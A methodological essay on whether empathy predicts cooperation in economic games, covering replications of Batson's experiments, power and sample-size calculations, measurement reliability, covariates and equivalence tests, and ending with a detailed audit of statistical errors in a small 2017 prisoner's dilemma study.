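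The evidence that empathy causes even simple helping has weakened. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the experiment about Janet, the lonely student, which had 22 and 32 participants in its original versions. With 280 students and a preregistered plan, they found that the instructions changed reported empathy mostly as expected but did not significantly change how much people helped. A sample of that size would probably miss an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation or less.

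In McCauley and colleagues' experiment, students who felt more empathy helped more. This correlation doesn't establish that empathy causes helping, because kind people may both feel more empathy and help more. The randomized comparison could test for causation, and it showed no clear effect. Without random assignment, the correlation could have been mistaken for evidence that empathy causes helping.

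### Other explanations for Batson's results

Participants can probably guess the purpose of an experiment that has them read a sad note from the other player, try to imagine that player's feelings, and then decide how to treat them. Those who want to help the experimenter may report sympathy and cooperate. This could explain the results of both Batson and Moran's study and Batson and Ahmad's, because participants gave up little by cooperating when the stakes were low or they made only one decision.

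Lönnqvist and Walkowitz's experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. Their participants had to write about how their decision would affect the recipient, which hints even more strongly at what the experimenter expects, yet very few changed their choice. People might still act on a guess about what the experimenter expects when doing so costs 50 cents but not when it costs €3. Guessing might also affect only the ratings, as Lönnqvist and Walkowitz concede about their own manipulation check. A researcher can test for guessing by showing the materials to a separate group of people and asking them what the experimenter expects. If they predict more cooperation after the note, a positive result in the main study could be due to either empathy or guessing.

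People may also worry about what the other player will think of them. *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing* (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2026) examined this with 100 Japanese students who divided ¥500 with someone else. Half learned that the recipient had just lost ¥400 of a ¥500 payment in a lottery. Some also learned that the recipient would see the amount given and the giver's room number, while others learned that the recipient would not know about the game.

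When the recipient would know, students gave an average of ¥318 to a person who had lost money and ¥192 to a person who had not. When the recipient would not know, they gave ¥210 and ¥229 respectively, and the difference was not significant. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that misfortune increases generosity because people want to avoid criticism.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Students told about the loss reported no more empathic concern than the others, so the experiment may have tested responses to an unlucky recipient without inducing empathy. Telling students that the recipient would identify them also did not change how much they said they cared about their reputation. The result is still a good reason to keep choices private, because if the note's supposed writer learns the participant's decision, embarrassment as well as concern could influence it.

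Experimenters normally have to invent the other player so that every participant receives the same note and, in Batson and Ahmad's case, the same defection. Participants who realize the other player is invented have no reason to help, and researchers often drop them from the analysis. The effects in McAuliffe and colleagues' meta-analysis come from participants who, as far as the team could tell, did not suspect deception.

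Dropping people after they have read the note can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose 9 of 20 people in the empathy group cooperate, and 3 of the 11 defectors say the sad note seemed too convenient. Without those three, the cooperation rate rises from 45% to 53%. If nobody in the other group is suspicious, because they didn't think hard about the note, the exclusions make the effect look larger than it is. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone.

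Researchers can also avoid deception. They can ask real participants to write about a recent difficulty, get their permission to share it, and pass the notes to the writers' partners in the game. Instead of inventing a defector, they can ask participants how much they would send if the other player sent nothing, as in the specimen protocol for the graded pound game. This question tests almost the same thing as Batson and Ahmad's experiment, and the answer can affect a real person's earnings.

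Batson's experiments used small groups, so the size of the effects is very uncertain. Even with a larger sample, the experiments would still concern players who have read about a particular person's trouble. In most one-shot games, a player knows only that the other person faces the same payoffs.

The content of the note could matter more than the instruction to imagine the other person's feelings. Cohen's participants read only about favourite foods and hobbies, and Lönnqvist and Walkowitz's knew nothing about the recipient. Both studies therefore asked people to imagine the feelings of someone with no obvious problem, and average empathy in the dictator game stayed below the midpoint of the scale even among those who did so. Batson's hypothesis predicts little altruism in these conditions, so it can explain the weak results. But the same reasoning implies that empathy has little to do with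 cooperation in ordinary one-shot games.

### From induced empathy back to the trait

The size of trait empathy's effect on cooperation depends on how much more empathy high scorers feel for the other player, as well as on how that empathy affects cooperation. Inducing empathy may therefore have a different effect from scoring high on a questionnaire, even though trait empathy is partly a tendency to feel empathy more often.

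The numbers already given are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation between trait empathy and cooperation. In the study of everyday life described earlier, trait scores explained 7% of the variation in one kind of momentary empathy, a correlation of about 0.26. If one standard deviation more felt empathy raises cooperation by 34 percentage points, as in the calculation for Batson and Ahmad, people one standard deviation higher on the trait would cooperate about 9 points more often. If half of all players cooperated, the correlation between trait and choice would then be about 0.18. If the increase were instead 16 points, as estimated from the dictator game, the correlation would be about 0.08, the same as the meta-analytic estimate for social dilemmas.

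The exact match is a coincidence, since the inputs are so uncertain. But the calculation shows that induced empathy can have a strong effect even if the trait correlation is very weak. In a game without a note, people who score high on empathy may have nothing to respond to, so the correlation could be even lower.

Cohen measured both kinds of empathy in the same people, which few researchers have done. Before the voting game, the students completed the empathic concern and perspective-taking subscales of the IRI. Among those told to stay objective, each additional standard deviation of empathic concern multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.6, although the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.1. If 18% of students with average concern cooperated, about 36% of those one standard deviation above average would cooperate, and about 8% of those one standard deviation below.

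Empathic concern did not predict cooperation among students instructed to imagine the other group's feelings. The instruction raised cooperation among students with low empathic concern scores and made almost no difference to high scorers. Perspective-taking scores were not significantly related to cooperation under any instruction.

Cohen suggests that people high in empathic concern were already inclined to cooperate and did not need the exercise. This fits McAuliffe and colleagues' finding that people usually feel concern without instructions, as well as two earlier findings that Cohen describes. Davis found in 1983 that empathic concern predicted willingness to help a woman with babysitting and chores, but not among people who had imagined her feelings. In experiments by Graziano and colleagues in 2007, similar instructions increased helping only among less agreeable people.

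The agreement between these studies makes the pattern more believable than Cohen's data alone would. The dissertation tested so many combinations of sex, guilt, empathic concern and instructions that one or two significant results would be likely by chance. However, McAuliffe and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bekkers and colleagues that did not support the pattern.

If inducing empathy really makes low scorers behave like high scorers, it is a poor way to look for an effect of the trait. A study that pools participants across instructions will then underestimate how well the questionnaire predicts cooperation among people given no instruction.

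Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence better by varying the note and leaving out the instructions. Participants complete the empathic concern subscale a week before the game. On the day of the game, half of them read a real note about the other player's recent misfortune, and the rest read one of similar length about an ordinary week. If high scorers cooperate more than low scorers only after reading about a misfortune, the trait probably works by making people respond to need. If they cooperate more after either note, general kindness or a sense of fairness is the more likely explanation. If reading about a misfortune raises everyone's cooperation equally, empathy may affect choices even though the questionnaire does not identify who will feel it.

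## Setting the sample size and analysing the data

Running the specimen protocol for the graded pound game with 200 participants would cost about £1,700. If the correlation between empathy and cooperation is as weak as the meta-analysis suggests, a study of that size would fail to detect it about four times in five.

### How many people a correlation needs

Researchers usually call a correlation significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong, whether positive or negative, in fewer than 5% of studies. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a correlation of a given size exists, and a common target is 80%.

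To find the sample size that gives this power, we need to know how much correlations vary from sample to sample. The variation is lopsided and depends on the true correlation, which makes it awkward to work with. In the 1910s and 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out a transformation that largely removes both problems:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

In samples of n people, z follows a bell curve with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. A result is significant if z is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, half of all studies would fall short, so power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. So z√(n − 3) must equal 2.80, which gives

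n = 3 + (2.80/z)².

For a correlation of 0.08, z is 0.0802. Dividing 2.80 by 0.0802 gives 34.9, and squaring that and adding 3 gives a sample size of about 1,220. The table lists the results of the same calculation for other correlations from the meta-analysis.

| Correlation | What it describes | People for 80% power | People for 90% power | Power with 100 people | Power with 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
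| 0.07 | Empathy and cooperation in social dilemmas, observed | 1,600 | 2,140 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.08 | The same, corrected for questionnaire error | 1,220 | 1,640 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.11 | Empathy and behaviour in all six games, observed | 650 | 860 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.14 | Concern for others in social dilemmas, observed | 400 | 530 | 28% | 51% |
| 0.17 | The same, corrected | 270 | 360 | 39% | 67% |
| 0.28 | Social value orientation in social dilemmas, observed | 100 | 130 | 81% | 98% |

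A study with 100 people is therefore large enough to test social value orientation but far too small to test empathy. The specimen protocol would cost about £10,400 with 1,220 people.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment with two equal groups needs about 2 × (2.80/d)² people per group for 80% power, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With 30 people per group, d must be at least about 0.7 to reach that power. If half of the comparison group cooperates, about 83% of the other group would have to cooperate to produce a difference that large.

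Inducing empathy is unlikely to have that large an effect. The earlier estimates were that one standard deviation of felt empathy changes behaviour by 16 percentage points, from the dictator game, or 34 points, from Batson and Ahmad's experiment. If the instruction to imagine the other player's feelings raises felt empathy by half a standard deviation, it would raise cooperation by 8 to 17 points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 67% takes about 130 people per group, and a rise from 50% to 58% takes about 600 per group.

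Testing whether empathic concern predicts cooperation more strongly in one group than in another takes still more people. If the correlation were 0.15 among people who read about the other player's misfortune and 0.05 among those who read about an ordinary week, a study would need about 3,100 people to detect the difference.

### What unreliable measurement costs

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not random error, and the relationship is

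observed r = corrected r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the game).

The corrected r is the correlation we would find if both measures were free of error. Empathic concern has a reliability of about 0.70, and Thielmann and colleagues put the retest reliability of behaviour in games at 0.70 to 0.80. A corrected correlation of 0.20 would therefore appear in the data as 0.14 or 0.15. Detecting it would take 350 to 400 people, whereas 194 would be enough with perfect measures.

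A single choice in a prisoner's dilemma may be less reliable than that. One source of the range, *Economic Games* (Baumert, Schloesser and Schmitt, 2014), covered dictator offers, rejections in the ultimatum game, and punishment and compensation in a three-person game, but no social dilemma. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025), American online workers played a prisoner's dilemma on several occasions, for payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0 points. Their choices correlated at 0.33 over two years, compared with 0.45 for the dictator game and 0.64 for social value orientation.

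Some of those people had probably changed in two years, and change is not measurement error, so we treat 0.33 as a pessimistic figure. If it were correct, a corrected correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.10, and the study would need about 850 people.

The meta-analysis corrected its correlations only for error in the questionnaires, not in the games. A researcher should plan the sample size with the uncorrected correlations. For empathy in social dilemmas, that means 1,600 people instead of the 1,220 implied by the corrected correlation. Correcting the result afterwards doesn't make up for a small sample, because it increases the margin of error by the same factor as the correlation.

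### What several games per person would gain

Averaging a person's choices over several games removes some of the error, and also some of what is peculiar to each game. If every game correlates equally with empathy, and any two games correlate with each other at c, the average of k games correlates with empathy more strongly than one game does, by a factor of

√(k/(1 + (k − 1)c)).

The table starts from a correlation of 0.08 with a single game and takes c as 0.40 for different games and 0.75 for the same game repeated.

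| Choices per person | Correlation, different games | People needed | Correlation, same game repeated | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 1,220 | 0.080 | 1,220 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 860 | 0.086 | 1,070 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 730 | 0.088 | 1,020 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 670 | 0.089 | 990 |

Adding a second, different game reduces the required sample by about 30% and takes only a few more minutes per person, so it is the easiest improvement available. A fourth game adds little further benefit.

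The games should all be social dilemmas, or the average will measure something else. Baumert and colleagues found that behaviour in their three games reflected four distinct but correlated dispositions. Boeckler et al. (2016) used factor analysis to group 14 measures of prosocial behaviour, which makes sense only for a researcher interested in prosocial behaviour generally. A prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game are a safer pair. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020) found that cooperation in public-goods games predicts behaviour in yes-or-no dilemmas with similar incentives.

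Some people may cooperate in one game to make up for defecting in another, so the researcher should also report the first choice by itself.

### Why significant results from small samples mislead

With 100 people, a correlation has to reach 0.197 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.08, every significant result in the right direction must be at least about 2.5 times the true value. Someone who reads only the significant studies will think the link is stronger than it is, even if every researcher was honest.

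Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The first, the exaggeration ratio, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The second is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Researchers calculate both from the sample size and an assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the study because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. The results for a true correlation of 0.08 are as follows.

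| Sample size | Power | Smallest significant correlation | Average size of significant correlations | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 7% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 2% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.13 | under 0.1% |
| 1,220 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.09 | almost none |

Exaggeration is the bigger worry here, because wrong signs become common only when power falls below about 10%. Gelman and Carlin show that even a large sample can be too small if the effect is small enough. Their example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Other research suggests that the true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, about one in five significant results from a survey of that size would point the wrong way, and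 significant estimates would on average be eight times too large.

Exaggerated results also lead researchers to make follow-up studies too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes medical researchers who plan a confirmatory trial around an inflated first estimate, recruit too few patients and then conclude that the drug has failed. A psychologist who planned a replication around an observed correlation of 0.24 would recruit about 135 people. If the true correlation were 0.08, the replication would have a 15% chance of detecting it.

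Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that the smallest effect that could reach significance in a study is a better guide to inflation. In a reply to an earlier blog post by Lakens, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Gelman had defended the measures as a way to understand how selecting significant results affects the literature.

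The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone judging a study of empathy. We can calculate the smallest significant correlation without guessing the true one, and it alone shows that a significant estimate from 100 people can't be accurate if the true correlation is 0.08. The exaggeration ratio depends on the true correlation we assume. If that were 0.17, the average significant result from 100 people would be about 0.26, only one and a half times too large.

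### When a correlation becomes stable

In one online study, the correlation between two motives was 0.69 after the first 20 participants and 0.26 after all 274. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) give this example in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* They simulated 100,000 samples for each of several true correlations, recalculated the correlation as each person was added, and recorded the sample size after which it stayed within 0.10 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.1, 80% of samples had settled by 252 people and 95% by 470. Their code contained an error, but the corrected version, *corEvol*, changes the 80% figure only slightly, to about 260 people.

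The sample of 250 people that many researchers take from this result as a rule is too small here. A range of 0.10 either side of 0.08 runs from −0.02 to 0.18, so a "stable" estimate could suggest no link or one as strong as the link with concern for others. Schönbrodt and Perugini say that keeping within 0.05 takes more than 1,000 people, close to what the power calculation requires. Correlations corrected for measurement error settle more slowly, at about 490 people in typical cases, according to *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019).

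### The main analysis

Before collecting data, the researcher should register one main test: one subscale (empathic concern, for Batson's hypothesis), one measure of cooperation, and fixed rules for excluding participants. For a yes-or-no choice, the usual method is logistic regression, which models the odds of cooperating. If 60% of a group cooperate, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The model is

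ln(odds) = a + b × concern + g × woman,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The regression finds the values of a, b and g that make the observed choices most probable. The number e raised to the power b is the odds ratio, which is how many times greater the odds become when concern rises by one unit.

Suppose 1,200 people play the pound game. This example uses only three empathic concern scores, 14, 20 and 26, to keep the table small. A real analysis would use each person's exact score.

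| Cooperators | Score of 14 | Score of 20 | Score of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 100 (48%) | 159 of 300 (53%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| Men | 88 of 200 (44%) | 147 of 300 (49%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

One unit of concern is six points, with zero at a score of 20. Without gender in the model, b is 0.248, an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.51). With gender, a is −0.030, b is 0.222 and g is 0.161. The odds ratio for concern falls slightly to 1.25 (1.06 to 1.47, p = 0.009), because women in this sample have higher scores and also cooperate a little more at every score. The odds ratio for gender is 1.17 (0.93 to 1.48), so the data don't settle whether women and men with the same concern differ in how often they cooperate.

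Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the researcher should convert them to cooperation rates. For a man who scores 20, ln(odds) is −0.030, the odds are 0.97, and the predicted chance of cooperating is 49%. For a man who scores 26, ln(odds) is −0.030 + 0.222 = 0.192, the odds are 1.21, and the chance is 55%. A six-point difference, which is half the range of scores in the sample, therefore changes the predicted chance of cooperating by between five and six percentage points.

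The correlation between concern and cooperation in these data is 0.09, so concern accounts for less than 1% of the variation in choices. The result is clearly statistically significant, but it is of almost no use for predicting what any one person will do. If the percentages were the same but the sample had only 120 people, the odds ratio would still be 1.25. Its interval would run from 0.74 to 2.11, however, and the researcher could not say whether caring people cooperated more or less than others.

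When about half of the sample cooperates, ordinary linear regression gives nearly the same answer as logistic regression, and its results are easier to interpret. Linear regression also suits the graded pound game, but the amounts people send rarely follow a bell curve, so the researcher should use standard errors that don't assume one.

### Which covariates to include

Covariates are other variables that the analysis holds constant. Gender is a good covariate because it can be related to both concern and cooperation, and empathy can't change it. But controlling for it is unlikely to change the result much. If the small gender gap in Capraro's data appeared in yes-or-no choices, gender would correlate with cooperation at about 0.045. If gender also correlated with concern at 0.3, it could create a correlation of only about 0.01 between concern and cooperation. Frei and colleagues likewise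 found that women's social value orientation was more generous than men's, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

The researcher should report the result with and without adjusting for related traits such as honesty-humility and politeness, but few studies are large enough to detect a link after adjustment. In the earlier example, holding honesty-humility constant reduced empathy's correlation with cooperation to about 0.03, and detecting a correlation that small takes about 8,700 people. A nonsignificant adjusted coefficient is therefore no evidence that empathy is irrelevant.

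Over-adjustment, a more serious mistake, means controlling for a variable through which empathy affects cooperation. Suppose concern increases cooperation only by making people give more weight to a stranger's payoff, which social value orientation measures. If concern correlates at 0.30 with social value orientation, and social value orientation correlates at 0.28 with cooperation, concern will correlate at 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 with cooperation. Adding social value orientation to the regression will reduce the coefficient for concern to zero, even though concern does increase cooperation.

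The main analysis should also leave out expectations, sympathy for the other player and giving in a dictator game, because empathy may affect all of them.

### Expectations as a possible mediator

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. For example, expectations would be a mediator if empathic people cooperate because they expect others to cooperate. The usual analysis estimates how strongly empathic concern predicts expectations, and how strongly expectations predict cooperation among people with equal concern, then multiplies the two estimates. If the standardised estimates were 0.20 and 0.40, the product would be 0.08, and many researchers would report that expectations "explain" the link.

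One survey can't show that empathic concern increases cooperation by raising people's expectations that others will cooperate. People may have adjusted their expectations to justify their choices, or a generally good opinion of people may have raised concern scores, expectations and cooperation together. All three explanations fit the same correlations, and a larger sample doesn't help to choose between them.

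Recording expectations before the choice helps a little. *The GIPO data* (Grosz, Fuchs and Back, 2025) describes a public data set with personality measures for 1,460 people. Of these, 699 also played public-goods games in groups of seven to nine and reported what they expected of one another during and after play. A researcher could use the data to see whether expectations come before cooperation or follow it. But players in those games could punish each other, so the results may not apply to one-shot dilemmas.

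An experiment is more convincing. The researcher can randomly assign players to two groups and truthfully tell one that 65% of players cooperated in an earlier session, and the other that 40% did in a different session. If the first group cooperates more, expectations affect choices. A separate study would then have to show that empathy affects expectations, for example by inducing empathy and asking people what they think the other player will do.

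### Testing four subscales

If none of the four IRI subscales is related to cooperation, and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is somewhat lower if the subscales are correlated. Testing men and women separately as well as together would make twelve tests and raise the chance to as much as 46%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subscale needs a p-value of 0.0125 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0125, the next with 0.0167, then 0.025 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

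Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for fantasy, 0.03 for empathic concern, 0.20 for perspective taking and 0.64 for personal distress. Under Holm's method, fantasy is significant, but testing stops at empathic concern because 0.03 is above its threshold of 0.0167. If the researcher had named empathic concern in advance as the only main test, 0.03 would have been significant. The other three results would be exploratory, although the one for fantasy would still give some reason to doubt that empathic concern explains cooperation.

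Correcting for four tests lowers the significance threshold to p = 0.0125, which also raises the sample needed to detect a correlation of 0.08 with 80% power from about 1,220 people to 1,740. The power to detect at least one of several correlated effects is harder to work out, but *Predictive Power Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) notes that researchers can find it by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial data sets with the correlations they expect, analyse each one as planned, and count how often the analysis detects at least one effect. Gelman, in the reply to Lakens, recommends simulating data before collecting any, which also exposes mistakes in the analysis code while they are still easy to fix.

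### Concluding that there is no link

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that empathy and cooperation are unrelated, since a study with 100 people would get one 88% of the time even if the true correlation were 0.08. To support the conclusion that any link is too small to matter, the researcher needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, which came from drug research, where companies use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

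The researcher first chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, say 0.10 in either direction, and then runs two tests, one to rule out correlations of 0.10 or more and the other to rule out correlations of −0.10 or less. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

With 1,220 people and an observed correlation of 0.02, the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so the researcher can conclude that any link is smaller than 0.10. With 100 people and the same correlation, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.18. This result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it, so the study was too small to be conclusive.

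If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 850 people for an 80% chance of ruling out correlations beyond 0.10. It needs about 1,340 people to rule out correlations beyond 0.08, the meta-analytic estimate, with the same probability.

The conclusion depends heavily on the bound. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for choosing one should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That rule is too lenient here. With 100 people, the smallest detectable correlation is 0.28, so researchers with a small sample could conclude that empathy is irrelevant after ruling out only correlations stronger than those found for any game in the meta-analysis. A bound of 0.10 is easier to defend, because a correlation of that size means that the more empathic half of a sample cooperates about eight percentage points more often than the less empathic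 half, and a smaller gap would be of little practical use.

For a replication, Lakens also describes setting the bound at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. In Batson and Ahmad's experiment, with 20 women in the empathy group and 40 across the other groups, that effect is about 0.42 standard deviations, or a rise in cooperation from 5% to about 18%. If induced empathy had no effect, roughly 70 people per group would usually be enough to rule out a rise of that size. One laboratory could therefore run a decisive check on whether the original study could have detected its effect, even though it could not estimate a small effect precisely.

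### Online and laboratory samples

Few laboratories can recruit 1,200 people, so online recruitment is the obvious alternative. About a fifth of the studies in Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis took place online. Frei and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their own panel in which social value orientation had a similar distribution among online workers and in laboratory samples. That similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't show that empathy predicts cooperation equally well in both settings.

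Online participants usually vary more than students, which makes a correlation easier to detect. If the standard deviation of students' empathy scores were 80% of other people's, a correlation of 0.08 would shrink to about 0.064 among students, and the study would need about 1,900 of them.

Researchers who run the study online have less control and lose some participants. Some people will misread the rules, and others will doubt that the other player exists. In a laboratory, experimenters can answer questions and show participants that other people are in the building. If careless participants add enough noise to cut the correlation from 0.08 to 0.06, the sample has to grow from 1,220 to about 2,200, which may cancel the savings from working online.

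Frei and colleagues began with 1,009 people, and 397 were still taking part four years later. They found no sign that selfish people were more likely to leave. The specimen protocol has a gap of only a week and should lose far fewer people, but the researcher still has to recruit enough on the first day to have 1,220 left on the eighth.

Experienced participants may also behave differently. People in the panel became slightly more selfish over the years, perhaps because they grew familiar with the tasks. A researcher can ask participants how many such games they have played and check whether the correlation is weaker among those who have played more.

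### Pooling across laboratories

If twelve laboratories each tested 100 participants and the true correlation were 0.08 everywhere, only one or two would find a significant link on their own. Researchers can combine the results by converting each correlation to Fisher's z, averaging the z values with weights of n − 3, and converting the average back to a correlation. The average z would have a standard error of 0.029, giving the combined test 78% power.

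This assumes that the true correlation is the same in every laboratory. Thielmann and colleagues' results suggest that empathy's true correlation with behaviour varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much variation, power falls to about 69%. Adding laboratories would then raise power more than recruiting larger samples in the existing ones.

If the laboratories pool individual choices instead of correlations, the regression should give each laboratory its own intercept. Otherwise, one laboratory with unusually empathic and cooperative participants could create a correlation in the pooled data even if empathy did not predict cooperation within any laboratory.

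*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) offers some support for pooling data across countries. In data from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and behaviour was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States. The study is about games, however, and translated empathy questionnaires may not work equally well everywhere. Using laboratories that share a language avoids that problem. All laboratories should use the same payoffs and instructions, and should agree in advance to publish every laboratory's result.

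## Auditing a small study, step by step

In 2017, Giulia Rossi, Alain Tcheukam and Hamidou Tembine of New York University Abu Dhabi published *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma*, the study with the prison payoffs. They concluded that perspective taking, empathic concern and fantasy "have an important effect on cooperative decisions". Their calculations do not support this conclusion, and a reader can repeat most of them because the appendix shows how each participant answered.

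### What the participants did

The 28 women and 19 men, aged 18 to 42, came from several countries. They completed the IRI and then a questionnaire about a prisoner's dilemma with an imaginary partner. The questionnaire had four yes-or-no questions, one for each combination of the two players' choices.

| | Cooperated fully | Cooperated partly | Did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 15 | 3 |
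| Men | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 17 | 21 | 9 |

The prison terms were hypothetical, so cooperating required no sacrifice and helped nobody. Rossi and colleagues describe the questionnaire as having "an empathic and moral emphasis", so participants may have been able to guess which answers would look good. They do not print the four questions. They call cooperating "confessing", although in the usual story a prisoner who confesses betrays the other one. If the questionnaire used the same word, some people may have chosen the opposite of what they intended.

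The paper reports "94 decision-makers" because it counts the imaginary partners as participants. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this kind of error inflating the units of analysis. The sample size is 47 because only 47 real people gave answers.

### Checking the questionnaire scores

The appendix lists how many times each person chose each answer, from A (does not describe me well) to E (describes me very well). These counts seem to use the original answers, without reversing those to the reverse-worded items. For example, Woman 7 gave two A's and five E's on perspective taking, which has two reverse-worded items and five ordinary ones. A person who always tries to see the other side would produce this pattern. Man 7 gave four A's, one B and two E's on personal distress, as a very calm person would.

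The averages suggest the same mistake. If the printed letters were already reversed, the women would average 12.6 out of 28 on empathic concern, compared with 21.7 for the women in Davis's sample. Without reversal, an average near 13 is unsurprising, because someone who gave the most compassionate answer to every item would score only 16.

The mistake also affects a later regression, in which Rossi and colleagues used each person's most common letter as that person's score. Even when the letters are right, changing one answer can change this score a lot. Woman 3 gave three B's and four D's on perspective taking, so she scored 4 out of 5. If she had changed one D to a B, she would have scored 2.

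Some totals are also impossible. The appendix lists nine answers for woman 6 on the seven personal distress items, and eight for man 10 on perspective taking, which also has seven items. Correcting the scores would require the original questionnaires, because the appendix does not show which letter belongs to which item.

### Sorting people into types

Rossi and colleagues next decided which subscales each person "belonged to", without stating a cut-off. Twenty-five people belonged to more than one subscale and eight to none. Only 14 belonged to exactly one: nine to perspective taking, three to fantasy, one to empathic concern and one to personal distress. The main correlations include only these 14 "pure" cases and exclude the other 33 people.

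Woman 15 is the only person who represents empathic concern. She answered A three times, C twice and D twice. If all three A's were on reversed items, her correct score would be 22, about average for a woman in Davis's data. Any other arrangement of her answers would give a lower score, so they don't suggest that she was unusually concerned about others.

The labels are also inconsistent. The main table assigns man 10 no type, while the appendix lists him under perspective taking, empathic concern and fantasy. For several groups, the appendix seems to have swapped the lists of people who do and do not belong to a subscale.

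### Where the large correlations came from

The paper reports a correlation of 0.63 between perspective taking and cooperation for the nine pure cases, and correlations of 1 for several groups, including groups of one person. These figures are suspiciously high, since the strongest correlation Thielmann and colleagues found for any of 51 traits was 0.26.

A correlation requires at least two people who differ. The paper does not explain its calculation, but the following figures reproduce the result. The cooperation rates come from the paper, but the numbers of people are reconstructed.

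| Usual answer on perspective taking | People | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 50% |
| C | 2 | 75% |
| D | 4 | 66% |
| E | 2 | 100% |

The last two columns correlate at 0.6347, the published figure. The same method reproduces the published correlations for the eight women in this group (0.7797) and for the three people in the fantasy group (0.9891). Rossi and colleagues therefore seem to have correlated the number of people who usually gave each answer with how often those people cooperated.

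This method measures whether people who give popular answers cooperate more, which has nothing to do with empathy. Swapping the A and E rows would leave the correlation unchanged, even though the least empathic people would then be the most cooperative. The method also treats an answer that nobody gave as having a cooperation rate of zero.

It also explains the correlations of 1. With one person, four rows contain zeros in both columns, and the fifth contains a 1 and that person's cooperation rate. If the person cooperates at all, the correlation is exactly 1, whatever they answered on the questionnaire.

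The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for all these correlations. With nine people, a correlation must reach 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of 0.63 has a p-value of about 0.07. But the calculation used only five rows, so the p-value is about 0.25.

A later table gives a perspective-taking score and a cooperation score for each of the nine people. The two scores correlate at 0.26, with a p-value of 0.49. The 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.79, which is so wide that the data provide almost no information about the link.

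The claims about spite have the same problem. Rossi and colleagues call the combination of empathic concern and personal distress "Empathy-Spitefulness", partly because the two subscales correlate at −0.35. Only woman 2 belongs to this type, and the correlation is between how often she used each letter on one subscale and how often she used it on the other. She cooperated partly, and even defecting would not have shown spite, because it also earns a player more.

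### The comparison group

Rossi and colleagues ran what they call a placebo test, comparing how steeply cooperation rises with perspective taking among the nine pure cases and among the eight people who belonged to no type. The slope was 0.25 for the pure cases and 0.50 for the comparison group. They acknowledge that they therefore can't conclude that perspective taking is the only thing that increases cooperation, but the result also gives no reason to think that it increases cooperation at all.

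The slopes are unreliable. The study used Theil's method, which calculates the slope between every pair of people and takes the median. Cooperation runs from 0 to 1 and the scores are whole numbers, so no slope can be greater than 1, yet the published lists include slopes of about 500. These probably come from pairs of people with the same score. The team seems to have added a tiny difference between their scores to avoid dividing by zero. If we leave those pairs out, as is usual, the median slopes are 0 for the pure cases and 0.25 for the comparison group.

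This does not show that perspective taking matters more in the comparison group, because nobody tested the difference between the slopes. Makin and Orban de Xivry stress that a claim about two groups needs a test that compares them directly. The groups also differ by sex, since eight of the nine pure cases are women and seven of the eight people in the comparison group are men. Two people in the comparison group usually answered D on perspective taking, as did most of the pure cases.

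### An analysis that uses everyone

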